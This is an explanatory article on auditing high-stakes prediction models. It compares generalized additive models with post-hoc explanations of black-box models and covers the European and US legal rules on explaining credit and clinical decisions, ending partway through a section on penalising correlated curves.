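# Auditing high-stakes predictions: generalized additive models compared with post-hoc explanations of black-box models

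## Additive models, black boxes and what an audit must establish

Hospitals, lenders and courts use statistical models to estimate how likely a patient is to die, a borrower to default or a defendant to reoffend. They have, broadly, two options. One is a generalized additive model (GAM), which computes its prediction by adding up one contribution per input, so anyone can plot each contribution as a curve and see the whole model. The other is a more complex model, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees. Nobody can plot such a model in full, so its users rely on separate methods, applied after training, to describe its behaviour. The difference matters most to an auditor, who has to establish what a model does with people's data and whether it is safe to use.

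*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US research project from the mid-1990s that set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. A readable rule-based model had associated asthma with a lower risk of death, because asthmatic patients had received intensive care, and the researchers assumed that the networks contained the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they decided against the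 networks because they could not find out which other patterns like it the networks contained.

A high AUC did not show that the network was safe to use. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so scoring asthmatics as low-risk, which made the network dangerous, would also help it do well on the test.

Lenders face a similar decision about credit applications. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* reports that the field used to assume a more accurate model had to be harder to understand. It lists additive models among several newer designs that appear to avoid this trade-off.

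Both cases involve tabular data, with one row per person and named columns such as age, blood pressure or number of late payments. Additive models compete with complex ones mainly on this kind of data. A single pixel in a photograph has no stable meaning, so a reader would learn nothing from a curve plotted against its brightness. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) likewise distinguishes tabular data, where the trade-off between performance and interpretability need not arise, from images and natural language.

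### How an additive model computes a prediction

A GAM has the form

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fp(xp)

The x's are one person's inputs, and y is the outcome, for example 1 if the person dies and 0 if not. E[y] is the expected value of y, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. The constant b0 is the same for everyone. Each f is a shape function, a curve that gives one input's contribution at each of its values. The curve can bend, flatten or jump, but it cannot depend on any other input. By convention, each curve averages zero over the data, so a positive value is an above-average contribution.

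If every curve is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary linear or logistic regression. Allowing curves matters even in simple problems. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, fitted an additive model to the strength of 1,030 concrete samples. Strength rose almost linearly with cement content but followed complicated curves for water and age. They warn that the slopes of a linear model would have led readers to the wrong conclusions about water and age.

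The remaining symbol, g, is the link function, which connects the sum to the outcome. It is needed because a sum of curves can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, g is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. This turns 50% into 0, 10% into about −2.2 and 90% into about 2.2. The inverse, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts a total score s back to a probability.

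Contributions therefore add in log-odds and not in probability. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues fitted two decades after the original project, the curve for age runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for patients of 85 and over, a difference of 0.6. Taken as log-odds, that same 0.6 changes the risk by very different amounts, depending on where the patient's other characteristics have already put it:

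| Risk before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after adding 0.6 | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.00 | 1.8% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.60 | 16.8% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.60 | 64.6% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.80 | 94.3% |

In each row the odds, p/(1 − p), grow by the same factor of about 1.82, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point in the first row and by almost fifteen in the third. An auditor reading a GAM's curve can say that a given input value shifts the score by the same amount for everyone, and that a higher score always means a higher risk. The curve alone does not show how many percentage points the input adds for a given person.

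### From smooth curves to small trees

Additive regression dates from around 1981. In *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989) credit it to the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle, and describe the additive model as more flexible than a linear model and easier to interpret than an unrestricted surface.

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, then extended the additive approach to logistic regression and related methods, including one for survival times. They replaced the weighted sum of inputs in each method with a sum of smooth functions. A smoothing procedure estimated these functions from the data, so the statistician no longer had to guess in advance whether an effect was, say, quadratic. Their book *Generalized additive models* followed in 1990.

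Statisticians usually fitted the curves with splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly together. In 2012 Lou and colleagues instead built the curves from many small decision trees, each using a single input. This cut prediction error by about 5% on average compared with earlier GAMs. Random forests, which average many unrestricted trees, still had lower error. Lou and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another, because a sum of separate curves cannot express them.

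A year later, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) responded with the GA2M in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. A GA2M is a GAM with a small number of added terms that each depend on two inputs jointly. A reader can inspect such a term as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the contribution. The pneumonia model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM or GA2M of this tree-based kind. Recent comparisons with black boxes most often use EBMs to represent additive models.

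### Black boxes and explanations after training

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, usually cited by its 2019 journal date) is the best-known case against relying on post-hoc explanations. The paper calls a model a black box when it is too complicated for any person to follow or when its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret but not especially complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. The distinction matters to an auditor because disclosure solves the problem of secrecy but does not make a model with thousands of interlocking trees understandable.

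A post-hoc explanation is a description of a trained model's behaviour, produced by a separate method after training. Most such methods for tabular data feed the model altered inputs, record how the output changes and summarise the results. Some describe the model as a whole, such as the partial dependence plot (PDP), which shows the average prediction as one input is set to each of its values in turn. Others describe a single prediction, such as SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, and LIME, which approximates the model near one case. These methods are convenient because they need no access to the model's interior and work on almost any model. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that this generality is also a hazard, because the methods will produce a plausible description of any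 model on any data, with no sign when something has gone wrong.

### Should high-stakes decisions require a readable model?

Rudin's answer is yes, and she begins with accuracy. She writes that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared columns. In her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, spotting errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records arose, and processing the data again. A readable model can therefore end up more accurate.

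She then argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, the explanation could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that matched every output could misdescribe the model, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, in which case the linear model would misdescribe how COMPAS produces its scores even if it matched them closely.

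This argument is strongest against explanations meant to substitute for the model. Like an average, a narrower description can be exactly right about what it covers without reproducing the whole model. Rudin's proposal allows for this, since she would call such outputs "summaries of predictions" and reserve "explanation" for something stricter.

Her other objections are practical. A judge who knows something missing from the database, such as how serious the current offence was, cannot tell how far to adjust a score whose workings are hidden. Complicated inputs also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS takes more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half of all forms contain an error. When a result looks odd, the auditor has to check two models, the black box and its explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey that restates her case,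 points out that it can be hard to tell which one is wrong.

Rudin therefore suggests a possible rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She acknowledges that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, that applying the rule too broadly could deter companies from useful work, and that some applications may need a black box, though she had not encountered one.

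In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Grote describes an opposing view, associated with London and with Durán and Jongsma, that accuracy takes priority over explainability. On this view, doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands once there is good evidence that they work, so predictive models should, for consistency, be held to the same standard. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a stronger claim from Watson and colleagues that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. The comparison with drugs is fair, but it assumes that models have the kind of evidence required for drugs. The pneumonia networks' AUC on past records could not have exposed the asthma pattern, but a trial on real admission decisions could have.

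Auditors often inherit systems that are already running, and Rudin's recommendation does not help them in that situation. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that explanations added afterwards are then the only kind available. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends the value of such explanations in medicine against the harsher charge that they are mere rationalisations.

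*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence for the black-box side. Selbæk and Hammer turned post-hoc explanations into predictors by adding up the effects attributed to each input, then compared the predictions with the real outcomes. Averaged over their datasets and four types of black box, the black boxes reached an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM built from splines and 0.895 for a predictor built only from SHAP values. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results count somewhat against Rudin's position, since an organisation could keep the more accurate model and still learn nearly as much as it would from the GAM.

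Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining advantage to interactions, which no additive explanation can convey. An auditor reading such an explanation therefore can't see the part of the model that makes it worth choosing. Selbæk and Hammer also say that a fidelity score does not settle whether a model is auditable or whether people can contest a decision.

The two camps disagree less about procedure than their slogans suggest. Molnar and colleagues, who work on post-hoc methods, advise starting with simple models, then trying GAMs, and accepting a complex model only if the performance gain is both significant and relevant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) agrees with Rudin about who carries the burden of proof, but adds that the claim of equal accuracy "must be tested, not assumed".

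### Five questions for an audit

An audit here means trying to answer five questions about a model and whatever explains it. An additive form guarantees a good answer to only one of them, whether the explanation matches what the model computes. The answers to the other four depend on the data, the fitting method and the people involved.

1. Does the explanation equal the computation? With a GAM, anyone can read the heights off the curves, add the constant and arrive at the model's own score. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) calls this kind of explanation an identity and the post-hoc kind an estimate. The usual word for the degree of match is faithfulness.

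2. Is the explanation unique? Raising one curve by 1 everywhere and lowering another by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so two different sets of plots can describe the same model. Fixing each curve's average at zero removes that particular ambiguity, but interaction terms bring in others.

3. Do the data settle it? Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several GAMs on the same records of Florida defendants. The models were about equally accurate, yet one showed no effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending and another showed a strong one. Each set of curves was a faithful account of its own model.

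4. Can the auditor find harmful patterns and correct them? The pneumonia researchers could repair their logistic regression by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or above. Doing the same inside a neural network meant retraining it or altering the data, and only for the patterns they already knew about.

5. Can people use it? The pneumonia GA2M has 56 terms, each with its own plot, and a doctor or loan officer may not notice the one that is wrong. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* cites a study by Bell and colleagues, in two areas of public policy, which found that interpretable models were not necessarily easier to explain to people than black boxes.

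## What courts and regulators require an explanation to do

Legal rules on explanation cover only some of these five questions, and which ones they cover depends on who will read the explanation. One document rarely serves both loan applicants and the people who check the model. An applicant who is refused needs a short, true account that lets her correct a mistake or contest the decision. A supervisor, or a bank's own validator (the specialist who checks a model before the bank relies on it), needs enough detail to find faults that affect people who never complain.

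### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

The leading European case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), concerns a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The firm told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the rating.

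CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had breached this duty, but the firm disclosed nothing more. The Vienna court responsible for enforcing the finding asked the CJEU what the firm had to tell her.

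The Vienna court had already appointed an expert, who listed the minimum information CK should receive: her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her on each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. For a GAM built from small trees, this list would cover nearly the whole model, since each of the model's curves is a series of intervals with one value apiece. The expert also wanted CK to see scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's explanation.

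The CJEU instead held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because an ordinary person could not use them. Under official guidelines the court cited, the firm does not have to disclose its full algorithm to her, but a complicated model does not excuse it from explaining. The court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right to an explanation, which is to let people state their view of an automated decision and contest it.

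The words "actually applied" are important for an auditor because they amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. An account of a simpler substitute model that reaches similar scores would not obviously satisfy this requirement. Applying it to CK's case, the court said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the "equal weighting" account.

The judges also suggested that a company could explain a result by telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different one. They left it to the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough for CK. The CJEU interprets EU law and the national court then settles the dispute, according to the CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

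A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that a state cannot decide the outcome in advance. An authority may therefore examine a formula that the applicant never receives, leaving an auditor to check whether it matches the explanation she did receive.

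The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It can apply to a scoring firm even when another company makes the final decision, as the phone operator did when it refused CK. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, cites the CJEU's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone.

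### The AI Act and the date of Article 86

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Two of its articles concern explanation, and they protect different people.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's capabilities and limits. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone harmed by a decision may obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment and law enforcement. It does not cover medical devices that count as high-risk only because of product safety law.

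Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Its main addition to the GDPR therefore concerns decisions that a person actually makes, based partly on the system's output. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 13, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those sections will apply to the stand-alone systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. For medical devices and other regulated products, National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028.

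On its wording, Article 86 already applies. It is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, every provision without a date of its own applies from 2 August 2026. The law firm guide A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the chart in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) both use that date for provisions the amendment left unchanged.

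Two other provisions make it doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle because it exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers every credit model in use today and applies to Article 86 as well. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until a court rules on these points, a person refused credit on the basis of an existing model has a much stronger claim under the GDPR.

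### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, through a rule called Regulation B, requires lenders to state the specific principal reasons for refusing an application. The same requirement applies when a lender closes an account or worsens its terms for one customer.

*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains how this applies to complex models. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". The bureau publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, but a lender may not tick the closest one if it isn't the real reason. If a model rejected someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. Nor would "purchasing history" if the rejection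 was based on purchases at a particular type of shop. The lender does not have to explain why a factor predicts repayment, but it must name the factor even if its link to repayment would puzzle the applicant.

The earlier *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) stated that the duty to give reasons for a refusal applied even to lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, but the duty did not change, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, and circulars impose no legal requirements of their own. An auditor should therefore test a lender's notices against the regulation, whatever the standing of the 2023 circular.

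### One refusal, two principal reasons

A GAM seems well suited to the duty to explain a decision, because it shows which factors the model actually used and exactly how much each contributed to the score. However, these contributions do not determine which reason is the principal one.

Suppose a lender uses a GAM without interaction terms and refuses an applicant. The score is the log-odds of repaying, so a negative contribution counts against her. Relative to the average applicant, she gets −0.9 for utilisation (the share of her credit limit she has used), −0.5 for the length of her credit history and −0.3 for recent inquiries by other lenders. The highest possible values on these three curves are +0.2, +1.1 and +0.1, respectively.

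| Input | Her contribution | Best attainable | Shortfall from average | Shortfall from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | −0.9 | +0.2 | **0.9** | 1.1 |
| History length | −0.5 | +1.1 | 0.5 | **1.6** |
| Inquiries | −0.3 | +0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The main reason for the refusal depends on the reference point. It is utilisation if the applicant is compared with the average applicant, and history length if she is compared with the best attainable values. Both rankings follow correctly from the same curves. The first shows where she differs most from other applicants, and the second shows where she lost the most points. Even an exact decomposition therefore needs a stated reference point. SHAP values also depend on a baseline.

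The official commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to identify its reasons for denying credit. The lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

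These two methods can also disagree. Suppose the applicants who only just passed average −0.5 for utilisation, +0.2 for history length and zero for inquiries. She falls short of those averages by 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so history length again comes first. The lender could truthfully give either factor as the main reason.

With three inputs, all three reasons would fit on the notice and the reference point would change only their order, but with thirty it can determine which reasons the applicant sees at all. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that used a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four, in order of their effect. The size of each effect also depends on the reference point chosen.

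The CJEU's suggestion, to tell people what would have changed the result, gives another answer. Suppose the passing mark is a total of −0.4 on these three inputs. Her total is −1.7, so she is 1.3 short. Bringing utilisation to its best level would add only 1.1, but improving inquiries as well would add another 0.4, enough to pass. A long credit history would be enough on its own, adding 1.6, but she can get one only by waiting. These sums are exact because the model is additive. This explanation is probably the most useful for an applicant who wants to reapply next year, though it does not rank the reasons for this refusal.

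An auditor should check that the lender chose its reference point in advance and used it for everyone, since a lender that chose case by case could avoid giving awkward reasons. The auditor should also check whose data the lender used to train its GAM. If it used only customers it had accepted, a contribution of zero represents the average accepted customer, not the average applicant.

### What supervisors and clinicians need

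Bank supervisors are interested in the model as a whole. On 17 April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, but not generative or agentic AI.

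The agencies want validators to examine a model's design, assumptions and data, compare its predictions with what later happened, and keep monitoring it in use. They also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get the model changed. These requirements go well beyond a list of reasons for one refusal. For instance, a correct list of reasons for one asthmatic pneumonia patient's low risk score would not have revealed that the score was low because earlier patients with asthma had received intensive care.

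The guidance covers explainability only briefly. The agencies write that for some models it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" than to evaluate the models' underlying theory. They do not rank these options or specify how faithful the interpretability measures must be to the model. They also state that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, which gives banks some reason to prefer simpler models. But SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices.

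Banks often buy models from vendors who don't disclose the code or data. The agencies still advise banks to understand the product's design, development data and performance, and to test its results. An additive model offers banks little help with this if the vendor won't show them its curves.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the US legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, enable health professionals to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, advises developers to describe the algorithm's logic, the underlying data and the validation results in plain language. Software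 that is too opaque for independent review can still reach hospitals, but as a regulated device.

### Does any rule require an interpretable model?

The GDPR ruling, the AI Act's articles on explanation, Regulation B, SR 26-2 and the FDA's guidance all let the organisation choose its model and regulate what it must be able to explain or demonstrate. None has a rule like the one Rudin proposes, which would bar black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well.

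The credit rules come closest to indirectly requiring an interpretable model. A lender that cannot identify its real reasons cannot lawfully send the required adverse action notice, and a European company cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision. Both may use a black box with a post-hoc explanation, but they risk giving a wrong explanation. A GAM largely removes that risk, though the lender must still choose a reference point and put the result into plain words.

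A company's duties to individuals also cover only the model it uses. Regulation B and the CJEU's ruling do not require it to tell people that another, equally accurate model would have given different reasons. Chang and colleagues' models of Florida defendants, for example, could have differed in this way.

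## Fitting an additive model and making its curves unique

When a company uses a GAM's curves to explain a refusal, it is describing one of many models it could have fitted. The fitted model depends partly on the fitting method, because different methods rest on different assumptions about the shape of a curve. Two sets of curves can also look different and still describe the same model. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer fitted the curves before interpreting their height or shape.

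### Penalised splines and backfitting

The traditional approach builds each curve as a weighted sum of fixed, overlapping bumps called basis functions, so fitting a curve means choosing the weights. The data alone do not determine a sensible choice. As Wood (2020) explains in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, a curve with complete freedom could pass through every data point, noise included, and take any path in between. The usual remedy is to subtract a roughness penalty for each curve from the log-likelihood and maximise the result:

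log-likelihood − ½ (λ1 ∫ f1″(x)² dx + … + λp ∫ fp″(x)² dx)

The log-likelihood is higher when the model assigns higher probability to the observed outcomes. The second derivative f″ is zero where a curve is straight and large in magnitude where it bends sharply, so each integral measures how much one curve bends in total. Each λ controls how heavily bending is penalized for its curve. When λ is near zero, the curve follows individual data points closely, and as λ becomes very large, the curve becomes a straight line, which has no penalty.

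Software usually chooses the λ's from the data by cross-validation or marginal likelihood. Cross-validation leaves out each observation in turn, predicts it from the others and picks the λ's that give the best predictions. Marginal likelihood treats the penalty as a prior distribution over curves and picks the λ's that make the data most probable on average across curves drawn from that prior.

The software's output shows the result of this choice as effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of free weights left after the penalty. Wood fitted a curve to the global temperature record since 1850 with 50 basis functions, and the penalized curve had 11.7 effective degrees of freedom. In a model of eye disease among diabetic patients, the curve for the duration of diabetes had 3.3. The curve for glycosylated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar, had 1.0 because the procedure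 had reduced it to a straight line. An auditor may therefore see a straight line in such a model that the developer did not impose.

The penalty assumes that effects change gradually. If a hospital changes how it treats patients when they turn 65, a smooth curve will show the resulting jump in risk as a gradual slope. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) cites a finding by Chang and colleagues that very smooth GAMs missed sharp jumps that tree-based ones captured.

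The original method for fitting GAMs, backfitting, updates one curve at a time. It starts with flat curves. For the first input, it subtracts the constant and all the other curves from the outcome, then smooths what remains against that input to get the input's new curve. It does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing. Backfitting works with any smoother. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, used a small neural network as the smoother for each input, cycling through the inputs 40 times and centring each curve after its update. Wood's mgcv, a widely used R package, instead solves for all the weights together, which makes it easier to choose the λ's as part of the fit.

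### Boosted trees and neural networks

An EBM does not assume that its curves are smooth. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2026) describes the algorithm for training an EBM. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) applies an EBM to 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where the 2011 earthquake made the ground slide sideways. The settings used in that study give an idea of the scale of each training step.

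1. The software divides the range of each input into bins and ignores differences within a bin.
2. It gives every case the same starting score, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data. About 42% of the Christchurch sites had slid, so the starting score was about −0.33.
3. It computes the residuals, meaning the gaps between the outcomes and the current predictions. It fits a very small decision tree to them using only the first input, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the score. The Christchurch trees had at most three leaves, and the fraction, called the learning rate, was 1%.
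4. It recomputes the residuals and repeats the step with the second input, then the third, until it has used them all. This makes one round. Hsiao and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 rounds, but training stopped early if 50 rounds in a row brought no improvement on held-out data.
5. It adds up all the trees that used a given input. Each tree is constant between its cut points, so the sum is a step function, and this is the input's shape function.
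6. It repeats the whole process on different random samples of the data and averages the resulting curves, a technique called bagging.

After fitting the single-input curves, the software fits a small two-input tree to the residuals for every possible pair of inputs and ranks the pairs by how much error each tree removes. It then boosts the best few pairs in the same round-robin way. Hsiao and colleagues had only five inputs, so they could keep all ten pairs.

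With a low learning rate, each tree changes the score so little that the order of the inputs within a round has almost no effect. However, these descriptions fit older versions of the software better than the current one. InterpretML, the library that implements EBMs, now sets a parameter called greedy_ratio to 10 by default, which mixes in steps that work on whichever input reduces the error most, instead of taking the inputs in turn. Setting it to 0 gives training similar to that of version 0.5.0 and earlier. The library's page on *Smoothing EBMs* also describes early rounds in which the trees cut at random points, producing a smooth baseline before later rounds fit any sharp transitions. An auditor should therefore record the version and settings along with the curves.

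Neural additive models (NAMs), which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, give each input its own small neural network and add up the outputs. All the networks are trained together by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The resulting curves are continuous, but the basic method does not directly penalise bending. How jagged they become depends on the networks' size, the type of unit and how long training lasts. Agarwal and colleagues designed a unit that let the curves follow sharp jumps, and it was flexible enough to fit pure noise. According to Zhang and colleagues, later work found that standard units did better in practice. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different curves.

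### Constants that move between curves

Centring makes each curve average zero over the training data, so a constant can't be added to one curve and subtracted from another. Wood recommends this constraint because it gives the narrowest confidence intervals for the curves, whereas some simpler alternatives give "tremendously wide" ones.

Centring makes a feature's contribution depend on which patients are in the training data. Suppose each year of age adds 0.02 to a patient's log-odds of dying. The centred curve gives a 60-year-old a contribution of +0.2 if the training patients are 50 years old on average, but −0.2 if they are 70 on average. The two curves have the same slope, and with suitable constants they belong to models that make identical predictions. The patient's age appears to lower her risk only on the second curve, because each curve compares her with the average patient in its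 own training data.

Centring also changes the meaning of the constant. An EBM's constant starts as the log-odds of the outcome in the training data, but Hsiao and colleagues point out that after centring it is the average score. The two values differ because the log-odds of an average risk does not equal the average of the log-odds.

### Inputs that duplicate one another

Suppose two columns contain the same number in every record, so x1 = x2. One model has the score 0.8x1 + 0.2x2 and another has 0.2x1 + 0.8x2. Both scores equal x1 on these records, so no test on such data can tell the models apart. But for a new person with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the first model gives a score of 0.6, which is a risk of 65%, and the second gives −0.6, a risk of 35%. The score 3x1 − 2x2 fits the records equally well and puts this person's risk above 99%.

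This problem differs from that of the constants because the two formulas are different models, even though they give the same predictions on the data. Each model's curves describe it correctly, but the data fit both equally well, so the fitting method determined the choice between them.

Statisticians call this situation concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, give a formal definition. For centred curves, it amounts to saying that there are functions g1 to gp, of a type the method can fit and not all zero on the data, for which

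g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gp(xp) = 0 in every record.

Adding a multiple of these functions to the fitted curves then changes the plots but none of the predictions on the data. In the example, g1(x1) = x1 and g2(x2) = −x2, and subtracting 0.6 times this pair turns the first formula into the second. Approximate concurvity, where the sum is close to but not exactly zero, is more common in real data. One set of curves then fits best, but others fit almost as well.

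The problem may not show up in a table of correlations between the inputs. Siems and colleagues drew x1 from a bell curve centred on zero and set x2 to its absolute value. The two inputs are uncorrelated, but a V-shaped curve of x1 reproduces x2 exactly. When they trained a NAM to predict x2 from both inputs, the outputs of its two curves had a correlation of 0.92.

More data help with only some kinds of concurvity. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes concurvity in the population from concurvity in the sample. Age and year of birth in a single-day survey are an example of the first, since they almost duplicate each other however many people take part. Concurvity confined to the sample arises when flexible curves happen to match on the available records. It may disappear as records accumulate, though more flexible curves need more records. Even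 when the curves are unique in principle, strong dependence between inputs amplifies the errors in estimating them.

Given two identical columns, the fitting methods would divide the effect between them differently. Backfitting that starts with x1 gives it nearly the whole effect, because smoothing against x1 leaves almost nothing for x2 to explain. Round-robin boosting splits the effect almost equally. With a learning rate of 1% and trees that could each capture the entire residual, x1 would get 50.25% of the effect and x2 would get 49.75%. The greedy steps in current EBMs do not alternate between columns, so they need not produce an equal split. A NAM's split depends on its random starting weights. If the total effect is x1, as before, the person with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 gets a risk of about 73% from backfitting and 50% from round-robin boosting.

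For spline models, mgcv includes a diagnostic. It divides a curve into a part that the model's other terms could reproduce and a remainder, and reports the relative size of the first part on a scale from 0 (no problem) to 1 (the data cannot separate the curves at all). R Documentation's *GAM concurvity measures* describes three versions:

- "Worst" gives the highest value for any curve the term could have had, which is pessimistic.
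- "Observed" uses the curve the model actually fitted and can be too optimistic.
- "Estimate" measures how well the other terms' basis functions can explain this term's own. It avoids both faults but is harder to interpret.

An auditor should compare each term with each of the others and with all of them combined, because several inputs together may reproduce a curve that no single input could.

In 2023, Siems and colleagues knew of no software for NAMs and similar models that reported concurvity. An auditor can check any GAM for it by taking one input's contribution for each record and fitting an additive model to predict that contribution from the other inputs. If the predictions are very accurate, the data do not determine that input's curve well.

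### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues propose a remedy that works during training. They add a penalty, called a regulariser, to the prediction error:

λ × the average of |corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))| over all pairs of inputs

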